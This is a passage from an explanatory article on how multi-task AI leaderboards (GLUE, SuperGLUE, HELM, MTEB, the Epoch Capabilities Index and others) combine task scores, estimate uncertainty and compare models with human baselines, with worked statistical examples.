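| QQP | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The reported gains are too small to detect reliably on WNLI, MRPC and SST-2. The best WNLI accuracy was already 94.5, so a model would have to get nearly every item right to show a detectable improvement. Card and colleagues predict that only 46% of the past comparisons they collected had adequate power, and most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. They also warn that a small test exaggerates the improvements it detects, because a modest true gain reaches significance only when chance makes it look larger.

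A two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors. To reach that power on GLUE's overall score, a new system would need a true lead of 1 point if $\rho=0.5$, or 0.6 points if $\rho=0.8$. In May 2021, the top six systems were within half a point of one another.

### Variation between runs

Standard errors based on test items treat each system as fixed, but training the same model twice with different random seeds can give different scores. The seed determines things like the starting values of new parameters and the order of the training examples. Differences between seeds may partly explain why a BLUE model's score on BIOSSES fell when another group averaged ten runs.

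Suppose the standard deviation between runs is one point on each of nine tasks. If a developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the model for each task, the run-to-run errors are independent and the overall score has a standard deviation of 0.33 points. If one training run produces the results for all nine tasks, a lucky run may do well on all of them, and the standard deviation can be as high as one point.

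Choosing the best run has a much larger effect. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who trains ten copies for each task and keeps the best one could gain up to 1.5 points on every task, and these gains don't cancel in the average. The real gain is smaller because the development set doesn't identify the best run perfectly, but part of a lead may come from the number of runs a group could afford.

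Large language models add another source of variation because they usually choose their words partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper introducing a software library for comparing models, two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. Asking every question $K$ times and averaging the results divides the second part by $K$. In his example, where the probability of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, asking twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times halves it. More repetitions can't cut the total by more than two thirds, because they don't reduce the part from the choice of questions.

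Turning off the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero doesn't necessarily help. In the same true/false example, the model would then always be right on a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always be wrong on one it used to get right 40% of the time. The variance is as large as with a single random answer per question, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce it.

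### Error bars for a whole suite

The formula for a macro-average needs a standard error for each task, which is harder to get for F1 and Pearson scores because they have no value for a single item. The bootstrap solves this by simulation. It randomly draws as many items from each task's test set as the set contains, with replacement, so some items repeat and others are left out. It then scores every system on the same draw and averages the task scores as the benchmark does. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a range for each overall score and, more usefully, for each difference between two systems. The intervals for the clinical benchmark BRIDGE come from this method.

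Such intervals are too narrow if they treat related questions as independent. In Miller's data, 9,622 questions on a reading test called DROP came from only 588 passages, and a standard error that took this into account was three times the naive one (1.34 points against 0.44). For a set of mathematics problems in several languages, the ratio was 1.9. A bootstrap can correct for this by redrawing whole passages or problems with all their questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for questions that appear in several paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the true ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

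That paper also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If a method finds a significant difference there much more often than its stated error rate, its error bars are too small. A leaderboard could run the same check by entering one model twice.

The *evalci* library applies these methods to many models and benchmarks at once. It handles paired questions, repeated answers and corrections for multiple comparisons, and directly reads the output of HELM and another common testing program. Its statistical methods are decades old, so leaderboards that lack error bars do so mainly because their makers haven't used the available methods.

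All these intervals apply to a fixed list of tasks. If the tasks are a sample of those an organiser might have included, the relevant uncertainty comes from how much the lead varies from task to task. On BLUE's printed scores, Base (P+M) leads Base (P) by an average of 0.16 points, but the ten differences range from −3.3 to 2.3, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The average has a standard error of 0.63 and a 95% interval from about −1.3 to 1.6. This calculation treats BLUE's datasets as a random sample, although they aren't one.

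Counting wins instead of points doesn't make a short list of tasks more informative. Himmi and colleagues give an interval for the share of comparisons that one system wins. If we allow a 10% chance of error, a system has to win at least eight of nine tasks to count as better under their formula.

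## Whether a single number serves the people who use it

A leaderboard with correct error bars can still rank models in an order few readers need. Someone choosing a sentiment classifier for a phone cares about size and speed, which GLUE's overall score ignores. A journalist may take the same score as a measure of how well machines understand English, although it comes from only nine datasets.

### Equal scores and unequal costs

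Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, borrow the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a good. They treat practitioners and leaderboards alike as consumers of models. They admit that this is an odd way to describe something inanimate, but it lets them compare two utility functions. In symbols:

$$U_{\text{leaderboard}}=g(\text{rank})\qquad\quad U_{\text{practitioner}}=u(\text{accuracy},\ \text{compactness},\ \text{speed},\ \text{fairness},\dots)$$

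A better rank never lowers $g$, and improving any one property never lowers $u$. Two models with the same overall score have the same rank, so $g$ is the same for both, even if a practitioner would prefer one because it is ten times smaller or much less biased.

Any gain in accuracy can be useful to a practitioner, but on a leaderboard a gain counts only if it moves the model past a competitor. Suppose a simple word-counting model scores 78% on a task, a small neural network 81% and the leading BERT-based model 92%. A lightweight model that scores 85% would suit many practitioners but would bring its developers little recognition. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point to the leaderboard for SNLI, an inference dataset, where most entries were large models with accuracies above 85%.

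One objection is that a test of accuracy doesn't have to measure anything else, and that developers build efficient models anyway because people want them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede the second point. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of its performance. ELECTRA trains far faster than earlier BERT-based models and does about as well on GLUE, so the overall score helped to show that faster training barely reduced performance. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky still expect that more people would build such models if leaderboards rewarded them, but they don't measure how many more.

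Since practitioners want different things, no single ranking can suit them all. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore recommend that leaderboards require developers to report each model's size, speed and energy use, and that leaderboards let each user re-rank the models. For a group with similar needs, organisers could estimate a common utility function by asking members, for instance, how much they would pay to cut a model's response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds. Moffat's defence of averaging depends on the same kind of market research.

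### What an average of available datasets measures

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no fixed dataset can measure a general ability such as language understanding. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

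Raji and colleagues' argument concerns construct validity, or how well a test measures what its makers or users say it measures. A test of general understanding should draw its tasks from a theory of what understanding involves. GLUE's designers instead informally surveyed colleagues, collected 30 proposals, and dropped many for practical reasons, such as licensing problems or scores that were already too high. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience". They note that GLUE covers only written English and barely tests how context changes meaning. It also mixes knowledge of the language, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which has no limit.

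The machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff illustrates the problem with averaging accuracies. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for sorting irises, but someone who wants to eat a wild mushroom needs at least 99%. Both accuracies have the same range, but the same score means something different for each task, so neither user can tell from the average whether the system is good enough.

An average of convenient datasets shows how a system did on those datasets, but broader claims need further evidence. The average can estimate performance on English tasks in general only if the nine tasks are a representative sample of some defined collection, and nobody has defined one. For it to indicate a common underlying ability, the tasks should rank systems similarly and the results should carry over to new tests. GLUE meets the first condition, since Zhang and Hardt found that its tasks rank 87 models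 in much the same order. But that agreement could come from anything that helps on all nine tasks, including model size. On the second condition, systems were still far behind people on GLUE's separate diagnostic set at about the time they passed the human average.

Even a score on a single task can be misleading. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* cites a test in which the language model BART answered questions from memory. Its accuracy on the WebQuestions dataset fell from 76% to below 2% on items whose question and answer were both absent from the training data.

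Raji and colleagues' argument that no finite test can measure a general ability would also apply to school examinations. Their objection is more convincing when applied to how designers choose tasks and what users claim from the results. They accept that GLUE can show whether a model does well across the included tasks, and that a test of knowledge transfer between tasks could measure something well defined. Testing transfer is close to the original purpose of GLUE, whose designers wanted to reward shared knowledge.

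Newer benchmarks often have the same weaknesses. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Describe it as a combination of several abilities | 61.2% |
| Give evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
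| Choose test items at least partly by convenience | 39.3% |
| Compare the scores with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concern a concept that researchers define in conflicting ways, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper often disagreed. On the 46 papers reviewed twice, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

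Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each component of a composite ability separately, but accept that combining them can be useful when no single measure is adequate. A benchmark's validity also depends on what people use it to measure. They consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a test of that subject, but want more clarity when people use it to test logical reasoning.

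### "Above human level" as a claim about an average

When DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021, Microsoft called it "an important milestone toward general AI", as Raji and colleagues report. Shavrina and Malykh tried to put humans back in first place, but their result depended on which columns they included. There are better reasons to doubt the comparison between DeBERTa and humans.

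A human score depends on who takes the test and how they prepare. To qualify for GLUE's human baseline, workers had to get at least 65% of a task's 20 practice examples right. Workers could look at the answers, so Nangia and Bowman set this low bar only to encourage some effort. On CoLA, the grammar test, the majority vote of five workers scored 66.4, while five linguistics doctoral students in an earlier study scored 71.3. Using the students' result would raise the human average by 0.5 points.

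Nangia and Bowman also found that on items where all five workers agreed, the human average rose from 87.1 to 93.7 and BERT's from 80.5 to 83.5, widening the gap from 6.6 points to 10.2. Unclear instructions had probably cost the workers points on the other items. When BERT was trained on at most 500 examples per task, its average fell to 68.5, far below that of people who had seen only 20. "Human level" on GLUE therefore meant the level of briefly instructed crowdworkers, while the systems compared with them were trained on up to 393,000 examples of a task.

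SuperGLUE's human scores come from several sources that used different methods. For most tasks, Wang and colleagues paid crowdworkers an average of $23.75 an hour, admitted only those who did at least as well as the median in training, and took the majority vote of five workers. The human score for WiC comes from an earlier paper and averages individual people's scores. The workers who set the human score on ReCoRD, a reading test, earned $3.60 an hour.

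The next table shows human scores on six of SuperGLUE's eight tasks and the range of scores from the five leading systems in early 2023. The figures are from *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*

| Task | Humans | Five leading systems | Test items people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 90.5–92.4 | 100 |
| COPA | 100 | 97.4–99.4 | 100 |
| MultiRC (F1) | 81.8 | 88.2–89.6 | 166 |
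| RTE | 93.6 | 92.6–96.0 | 500 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 77.1–77.7 | 300 |
| WSC | 100 | 95.9–98.6 | 100 |

Humans ranked eighth overall, yet all five leading systems scored below them on COPA, WiC and WSC. This can happen because, in an average, a large lead on one task can offset several small deficits. The top system, Vega v2, trailed humans by a total of 4.6 points on those three tasks but led by 6.4 points of F1 on MultiRC.

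That lead is doubtful because nobody knows what the MultiRC annotators earned and some of the dataset's labels are wrong. For a question about what changes an object's motion, the answer key lists "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. People can't reasonably be expected to learn such quirks, which a system can pick up from the training data.

The human leads are uncertain too, because people answered so few items. A group whose true accuracy on COPA was 97% would have about a 5% chance of getting 100 out of 100. On WiC, the human score has a standard error of about two points, and the gap to the best system is 2.3. Sampling error on BoolQ, RTE and WiC alone gives the human average a standard error of about 0.5 points, as large as the margin by which DeBERTa's ensemble beat it. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* concludes that the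 evidence didn't establish whether the systems or humans were better.

### What a common score made possible

Shared tests became standard in speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA and researchers at IBM promoted common datasets with an independent referee. Raji and colleagues write that researchers who used to get new results about twice a year could now evaluate an experiment every hour. Before a common database of faces appeared in the 1990s, face recognition developers had no sound way to compare their algorithms.

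GLUE had a similar role for pretrained language models. Its overall score quickly showed that BERT was a large advance. BERT beat the best launch baseline on every task except WNLI, where they tied, so any positive weights would have put it ahead. An overall score is a fair summary when one system is better on nearly every task, as happened several times in GLUE's early years.

A single number also saves readers effort. The 105 GLUE systems that Colombo and colleagues re-ranked have 945 task scores in total, and without an overall score, most readers comparing the systems would have to invent their own rule.

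A fixed list of tasks and a fixed scoring rule also make it harder for developers to report only favourable results. Dehghani and colleagues contrast GLUE with research on recommender systems, which has no standard set of benchmarks and where researchers can "make their own luck" by choosing datasets that suit their method. They checked papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, and all of them used GLUE.

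They also regard this uniformity as a danger. An average rewards well-rounded systems and penalises a specialist that is excellent at one task, even if a practitioner needs only that task. The choice of tasks can also influence which designs researchers pursue. Seven of GLUE's nine tasks involve a pair of texts, which favours models that compare the two texts word by word as they process them. Dehghani and colleagues point out that this is often too slow for large-scale use, and that other equally plausible tasks might have encouraged different architectures. These problems come from making one list of tasks the standard, so a better formula for the total wouldn't remove them.

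### Weights set by the user

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea of a leaderboard for every user into a website. Developers uploaded their models, and the site ran them all on the same hardware to measure performance, speed, memory, fairness and robustness. Fairness here is how often a prediction stays the same after names or pronouns in the text change, and robustness is how often it stays the same after typing errors or rewordings.

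The site combined these measures into a Dynascore. It first turned memory used into memory saved, out of 16 gigabytes, so that more was better on every metric. Then it converted each metric $M$ into points of performance. If $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the models from best to worst performance, then

$$\text{AMRS}(M)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\left|\frac{M(x_i)-M(x_{i+1})}{\text{perf}(x_i)-\text{perf}(x_{i+1})}\right|$$

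$$\text{Dynascore}(x)=\sum_{M}w_M\,\frac{M(x)}{\text{AMRS}(M)}$$

AMRS stands for average marginal rate of substitution, an estimate of how much of $M$ developers give up for one more point of performance. By default, performance has half the weight and the other four metrics have an eighth each, but users can change these weights. On sentiment analysis, shifting weight to speed and memory moved FastText, a small and fast older model, from last place to third, ahead of the much larger T5.

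The Dynascore thus makes explicit the exchange rate between metrics that GLUE and BLUE leave implicit. But the rate depends heavily on which models are compared. On sentiment analysis, RoBERTa and T5 are 0.54 points apart in performance but differ by 4.9 gigabytes of memory, a rate of 9.1 gigabytes per point. This pair raises the average rate to 2.4. Without T5 the average would be 0.68, and a gigabyte saved would count 3.6 times as much for every other model. The Dynascore therefore violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as min-max scaling does. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that scores change as models join, and describe the default rates as a starting point.

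The default ranking also places a baseline that gives every text the same label slightly above FastText, 57.9 to 57.4, although the baseline scores only 35.9 for performance and FastText scores 53.3. The baseline gets a perfect 100 for both fairness and robustness because its answer never changes.

Ma and colleagues calculate a separate Dynascore for each task rather than combining tasks, because some tasks are more closely correlated than others and this would bias the total. Their method lets users decide how much memory use matters, but it doesn't address how much a grammar task should count relative to a paraphrase task.

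### Scores that account for compute

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Efficient NLP*, introduced a benchmark called ELUE, which compares each model with a reference model that uses the same amount of computation. The reference is ElasticBERT, a 12-layer model that can stop after any layer. Running it at all 12 depths gives a curve $p^{EB}(f)$ of performance against FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations. If a system has $n$ versions with performance $p_i$ and cost $f_i$, its score on a dataset is

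$$\text{ELUE score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p_i-p^{EB}(f_i)\big]$$

The overall score is the plain mean over six datasets. DistilBERT, for example, uses 6,700 million operations, the same number as six-layer ElasticBERT. It trails that version by 2.2, 0.7, 3.5, 5.2, 0.9 and 2.8 points, so its score is −2.55.

Here ElasticBERT's curve determines how much a model's score must rise to justify more computation. Going from six layers to 12 doubles ElasticBERT's computation and raises its average from 89.4 to 90.5, so another model has to gain more than 1.1 points to justify the same increase. Because the reference is fixed, a new entry can't change the order of two others, which is an advantage over the Dynascore. But the mean over datasets still treats a point of accuracy, F1 or correlation as equal.

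The score can also depend on which versions of a model developers enter. RoBERTa's base model has a higher raw average than ElasticBERT, 90.8 against 90.5, and uses slightly less computation, yet its ELUE score is −2.22. This is apparently because Liu and colleagues also tested RoBERTa cut down to its first three, four and six layers, and it performs less well this way than ElasticBERT, which they trained to work with fewer layers. The negative score would mislead someone who plans to use only the full model.

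### All the scores and no total

*KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) lists every score in its results tables but gives no overall score. Its 11 datasets cover tasks that require looking up facts, such as checking claims and answering questions, and all are based on one copy of Wikipedia. The datasets use accuracy, exact match, ROUGE-L or F1. Petroni and colleagues note that the different metrics make comparison across tasks difficult, though they don't say that this is why they published no overall score.

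The KILT score combines two requirements within each item: a system should give the right answer and find the Wikipedia pages that support it. If an answer needs $R$ pages, and $r$ of them are among the system's top $R$ results, its R-precision is $r/R$. An item gets its usual points if R-precision is 1 and no points otherwise, so nobody has to decide how many points of accuracy a supporting page is worth.

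This rule separates systems that have the same answer accuracy. RAG trains a search component and a text generator together, while BART + DPR trains them separately. On T-REx, where the task is to supply facts about a named subject, both systems answer 59.2% correctly, but RAG has a KILT score of 23.1 and BART + DPR has 11.1.

KILT has no overall score, so it can also list systems built for a single task. BLINK only links names in a text to Wikipedia pages, so GLUE's rule against incomplete entries would exclude it. In KILT's tables it has the highest score on all three datasets for that task, leading by 32 points on one of them. A reader who needs a system for all 11 datasets still has to decide how much each one counts. RAG has a higher unweighted mean of the answer scores than BART + DPR, 48.0 to 45.6, but BART + DPR does better on four datasets, including the only one that tests conversation.

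## How multi-task leaderboards compute overall position in 2025 and 2026

KILT left readers to decide how much each task should count. Most leaderboard organisers in 2025 and 2026 still weight the tasks themselves and publish an overall score, usually a plain mean. Some group the tasks by category first, subtract the score expected from guessing, add up each system's ranks across tasks, or estimate a single underlying ability from all the scores.

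### Plain means and category means

The plain mean is easiest to defend when every task uses the same metric. *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can sort scattered records into folders. It has three families of 50 tasks each: meeting notes, discussion threads about software issues, and design proposals. It scores all 150 tasks with one metric, which measures agreement with the original folder structure, and the overall score is the mean of the three family scores.

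GPT-6.1 Sol came first with an average score of 82.3 across five harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its history. The next table shows the same average, recomputed for the models in second and third place.

| | Meetings | Threads | Proposals | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 48.8 | 72.9 | 92.7 | 71.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 53.2 | 62.5 | 92.7 | 69.5 |

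Sonnet ranks second only because of the 50 thread tasks. These tasks all come from three parent issues, so they provide much less independent evidence than 50 unrelated tasks would.

Other researchers average within categories first, as BLURB does. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of adding vision to language models and uses 12 text benchmarks to check that language ability didn't suffer. It sorts the benchmarks into four categories and averages the four category means. MMLU is alone in its category and gets 25% of the weight. COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, shares its category with four other benchmarks and gets 5%. A two-point lead on MMLU therefore offsets a ten-point deficit on COPA. In a plain mean of the 12 benchmarks, each would get 8.3% of the weight.

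### Scores adjusted for guessing

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran two versions of its Open LLM Leaderboard before closing it in 2025. The first used a plain mean. In a discussion on the site titled *Average Column*, a user called DaytonaPhil called the average "statistically invalid" and asked for its removal. The maintainers kept it, replying that the datasets differ in size but that they wanted to treat each task as one capability. GLUE uses a macro-average for the same reason.

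The second version rescaled each accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, and raised negative results to 0.

Hugging Face's *How the scores are calculated* gives one model's results on MuSR, a three-part set of reasoning puzzles. The table below shows the adjustment applied to these results. The accuracy on murder mysteries is calculated from the published mean and the other two accuracies.

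| | Options | Guessing | Accuracy | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 2 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 5.6 |
| Object placements | 5 | 20.0 | 30.1 | 12.6 |
| Team allocation | 3 | 33.3 | 22.0 | 0 |
| Mean | – | 34.4 | 35.0 | 6.1 |

The unadjusted mean of 35.0 is only half a point above guessing. The adjusted mean of 6.1 is easier to interpret but somewhat too high. The model did worse than chance on team allocation, and without the floor at zero, its adjusted score on that task would be −17.0 and its mean would be 0.4. Because the floor raises below-chance scores to zero but leaves above-chance scores unchanged, even a model that only guesses would average slightly more than zero.

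Adjusted scores can also mislead when they appear next to raw ones. Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre behind HELM, compared its own MMLU-Pro results with those on other leaderboards. A small Mistral model scored 0.279 on HELM and 0.230 on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The lower figure appears to be an adjusted score. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, so an adjusted 0.230 corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.307, higher than the HELM result.

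### HELM's change from win rates to means

Adjusting for guessing still leaves open how much a point on one task is worth on another. HELM's earlier leaderboards avoided this question by using the mean win rate. One of them was the smaller benchmark that Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, introduced for testing general abilities. If system $i$ beats $b_{it}$ of the other $L-1$ systems on task $t$, its mean win rate over $n$ tasks is

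$$W_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{b_{it}}{L-1}$$

In March 2025, Stanford CRFM switched from the mean win rate to the mean score for a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities. CRFM said the mean win rate depends on which models are compared and is sensitive to small changes in task scores that swap ranks. Four of the leaderboard's five tasks already had scores between 0 and 1. The fifth, a dialogue test, has scores $x$ from 1 to 10, which HELM converts to $(x-1)/9$.

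HELM Long Context, a September 2025 leaderboard, shows how much the choice of ranking rule can matter. It tests 11 models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and ranks them by mean score. In two of its five tasks, models answer questions about a large pile of documents, using a single passage in one task and several in the other. Two more tasks are about novels, and in the last, models must find one of several nearly identical requests in a long conversation. The table gives the top five models, with win rates recomputed from all 11 and ties counted as half a win.

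| | One passage | Several passages | Novel questions | Novel summaries | Repeated requests | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.588 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.530 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.151 | 0.216 | 0.527 | 0.70 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.146 | 0.256 | 0.525 | 0.67 |
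| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.519 | 0.72 |

GPT-4.1 ranks first by both mean score and win rate, but GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick, second and fifth by mean score, swap places under the win rate. GPT-4.1 mini drops mainly because of the multiple-choice questions about novels. It trails Maverick by only 0.07 on those questions, but several other models score between them.

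Both of HELM's objections apply to this table. Maverick leads Gemini 2.0 Flash by 0.02 in win rate, but they would tie without a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which scores between them on summaries. On repeated requests, three models are within 0.002 of one another, yet each place there changes win rate by 0.02, as much as Maverick's whole lead.

Summaries are scored with ROUGE-L, and all 11 models score between 0.110 and 0.176, so this task can separate two models by at most 1.3 points in the mean. The questions that need several passages can separate them by 7 points. In the win rate, either task can separate them by 20 points. HELM's change made the order of two models independent of the other entries, but it also reduced the influence of summarisation only because ROUGE-L scores fall in a narrow range.

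Neither ranking of the four models is well established. They score within 1.1 points of one another, and with only 100 test items per task, the mean has a standard error of about 1.5 points by Miller's formula.

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (December 2025) keeps HELM's new rule, ranking models by their mean score on seven Arabic benchmarks. The top model, Arabic.AI LLM-X, had the best score on six of the seven, so the choice of rule hardly matters for first place. According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026.

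### Ranks and means side by side

Some organisers publish both rank-based and averaged totals. The leaderboard of MTEB, the benchmark for models that turn text into vectors, orders models by Borda count and also shows two means. One is taken over all tasks, while the other averages within each task type first and then across types.

The two means can rank models differently because some task types contain many more tasks than others. The second version of the English benchmark, from 2025, has 41 tasks of seven types, including ten retrieval tasks but only one summarisation task. Suppose model A is one point better on every retrieval task, model B is five points better at summarisation, and they tie elsewhere. A leads by $(10-5)/41$, or 0.12 points, on the plain mean, but B leads by $(5-1)/7$, or 0.57 points, on the mean by type. If they were the only two models, A would rank first under Borda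 because it wins ten tasks and B wins one.

BIOSSES, which gets a sixth of the weight in BLURB, is also one of the nine sentence-similarity tasks in this list, so it counts for 2.4% of MTEB's plain mean and 1.6% of the mean by type.

Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, also report both an average rank and a mean accuracy for 16 models, including several built for Italian, on eight benchmarks. For the mean accuracy, they average the metrics within each benchmark and then average across benchmarks, as GLUE does. They compute the average rank the same way, using each model's rank on each metric instead of its score.

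Ranking the models by mean accuracy or by average rank gives the same order for 119 of the 120 pairs. The exception is Google's gemma-3-12b and Mistral's Ministral-3-8B, which are fifth and sixth by mean accuracy but swap places by average rank.

| | gemma-3-12b | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 82.0 | 52.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.7 | 83.7 |
| Sum of the other six benchmarks | 409.1 | 433.4 |
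| Benchmarks won | 2 | 6 |
| Mean accuracy | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 5.1 | 5.0 |

Ministral wins six of the eight benchmarks, but gemma's 29-point lead in programming outweighs all six wins in the mean. Ranks reduce the effect of that result, since Ministral drops only five places there. The gaps between the two models in mean score and in rank are both small compared with the uncertainty Sassella and colleagues report, about 3 points for each mean and 0.4 and 1.0 places for the two ranks.

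The rules agree so well here because the models differ widely, with means from 21 to 86. HELM's four models were closely matched, so their order could change more easily from one rule to another. Sassella and colleagues warn that the order of the models depends heavily on which datasets they included, a choice that affects both totals.

When metrics have no common scale, some researchers report only ranks. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* tests six vision models that have to work out a task from one example. The metrics for its 12 tasks include F1, error in estimated distance (lower is better), and image quality in decibels (no fixed maximum).

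An average rank orders the models but hides how well they perform. For depth estimation in underwater scenes, copying the answer from the example gives an error of 1.64, while the best of the six models has an error of 2.16 and still gets second place. The benchmark guards against this by ranking copying as a seventh entry, and one model, PromptDiffusion, finishes below it overall.

### Ability estimates and the Epoch Capabilities Index

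Ranks and means both become awkward when systems have taken different tests. Statisticians who design school examinations solve this by estimating each candidate's ability together with the difficulty of each question. In their simplest method, the Rasch model, a candidate with ability $\theta_i$ answers a question of difficulty $b_q$ correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_q)}}$$

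A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is 2 higher has an 88% chance.

If all models answer the same questions, the ability estimate depends only on the number of right answers, so it ranks the models exactly as accuracy does. Stanford CRFM found that the two rankings were identical on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments.

The advantage comes when models answer different questions. In June 2025, the same group used 183 models' answers to estimate the difficulty of more than 78,000 questions. A computer can use these estimates to choose questions that suit a new model's estimated ability, because questions far too easy or too hard reveal little about it. For a Llama model that the group had left out of the calibration, selected questions gave a more accurate ability estimate than the same number of random ones.

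Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies this idea to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score, between 0 and 1, is

$$\hat{s}_{mb}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A computer chooses all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the expected scores come as close as possible to the real ones. This is how the index can compare models without a common test. Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and difficulties of 130 and 160. One model took only the easier benchmark and scored 88%, and another took only the harder one and scored 27%. Solving the equation for $C_m$ gives about 150 in both cases:

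$$130+\frac{1}{0.1}\ln\frac{0.88}{0.12}\approx 150 \qquad\qquad 160+\frac{1}{0.1}\ln\frac{0.27}{0.73}\approx 150$$

The difficulties are estimated from models tested on both benchmarks. If a model scored 88% on one and 27% on the other, the two benchmarks would be 30 points apart on the difficulty scale.

The equation also determines how much each benchmark counts. At an expected score of $\hat{s}$, one more point of capability raises the score by about $\alpha_b\,\hat{s}(1-\hat{s})$. The gain is largest at 50% and nearly zero close to 0% or 100%. With a slope of 0.1, a five-point rise in capability raises a model's expected score from 50% to 62% on one benchmark but only from 98% to 98.8% on another. A benchmark on which most models score near 100% therefore has little influence on the order of the best models, whereas a plain mean would give it the same weight as any other benchmark.

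The scale's unit and zero point are arbitrary, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all expected scores the same, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

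Epoch calls the scale linear, meaning that a rise from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as one from 100 to 110. This holds only if the equation uses the right S-shaped curve, since a stretched scale with redrawn curves would fit the same scores equally well. Stretching the scale would keep the models in the same order but might change conclusions about how fast they are improving.

Missing scores are less of a problem for this index than for a mean, but they still matter, and a model needs results on at least four benchmarks. Some results come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones, so Epoch also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. The equation assumes a single general capability, and Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very good in its field. Epoch therefore also publishes separate indices for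 mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

Epoch AI refits its whole statistical model whenever it adds scores, so a system's index can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. This could reverse the order of two nearly equal systems. Epoch publishes a confidence interval for each system, which helps readers recognise near-ties.

### A commercial index with chosen weights

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and compares their prices and speeds, chooses its weights directly. Version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, from January 2026, combined ten tests in four categories: agentic tasks (work in several steps with tools), coding, general abilities and scientific reasoning. Each category had a weight of 25%. If $w_k$ is the weight of category $k$ and $c_k$ is a model's score in it, the index is

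$$S=\sum_{k=1}^{4}w_k\,c_k,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{4}w_k=1$$

The weights reflect a judgement about what customers need, and readers who disagree can replace them. The next table shows the effect of changing the weights for two invented models. Its last column weights coding at 40% and each other category at 20%.

| | Agentic | Coding | General | Science | Equal weights | More weight on coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
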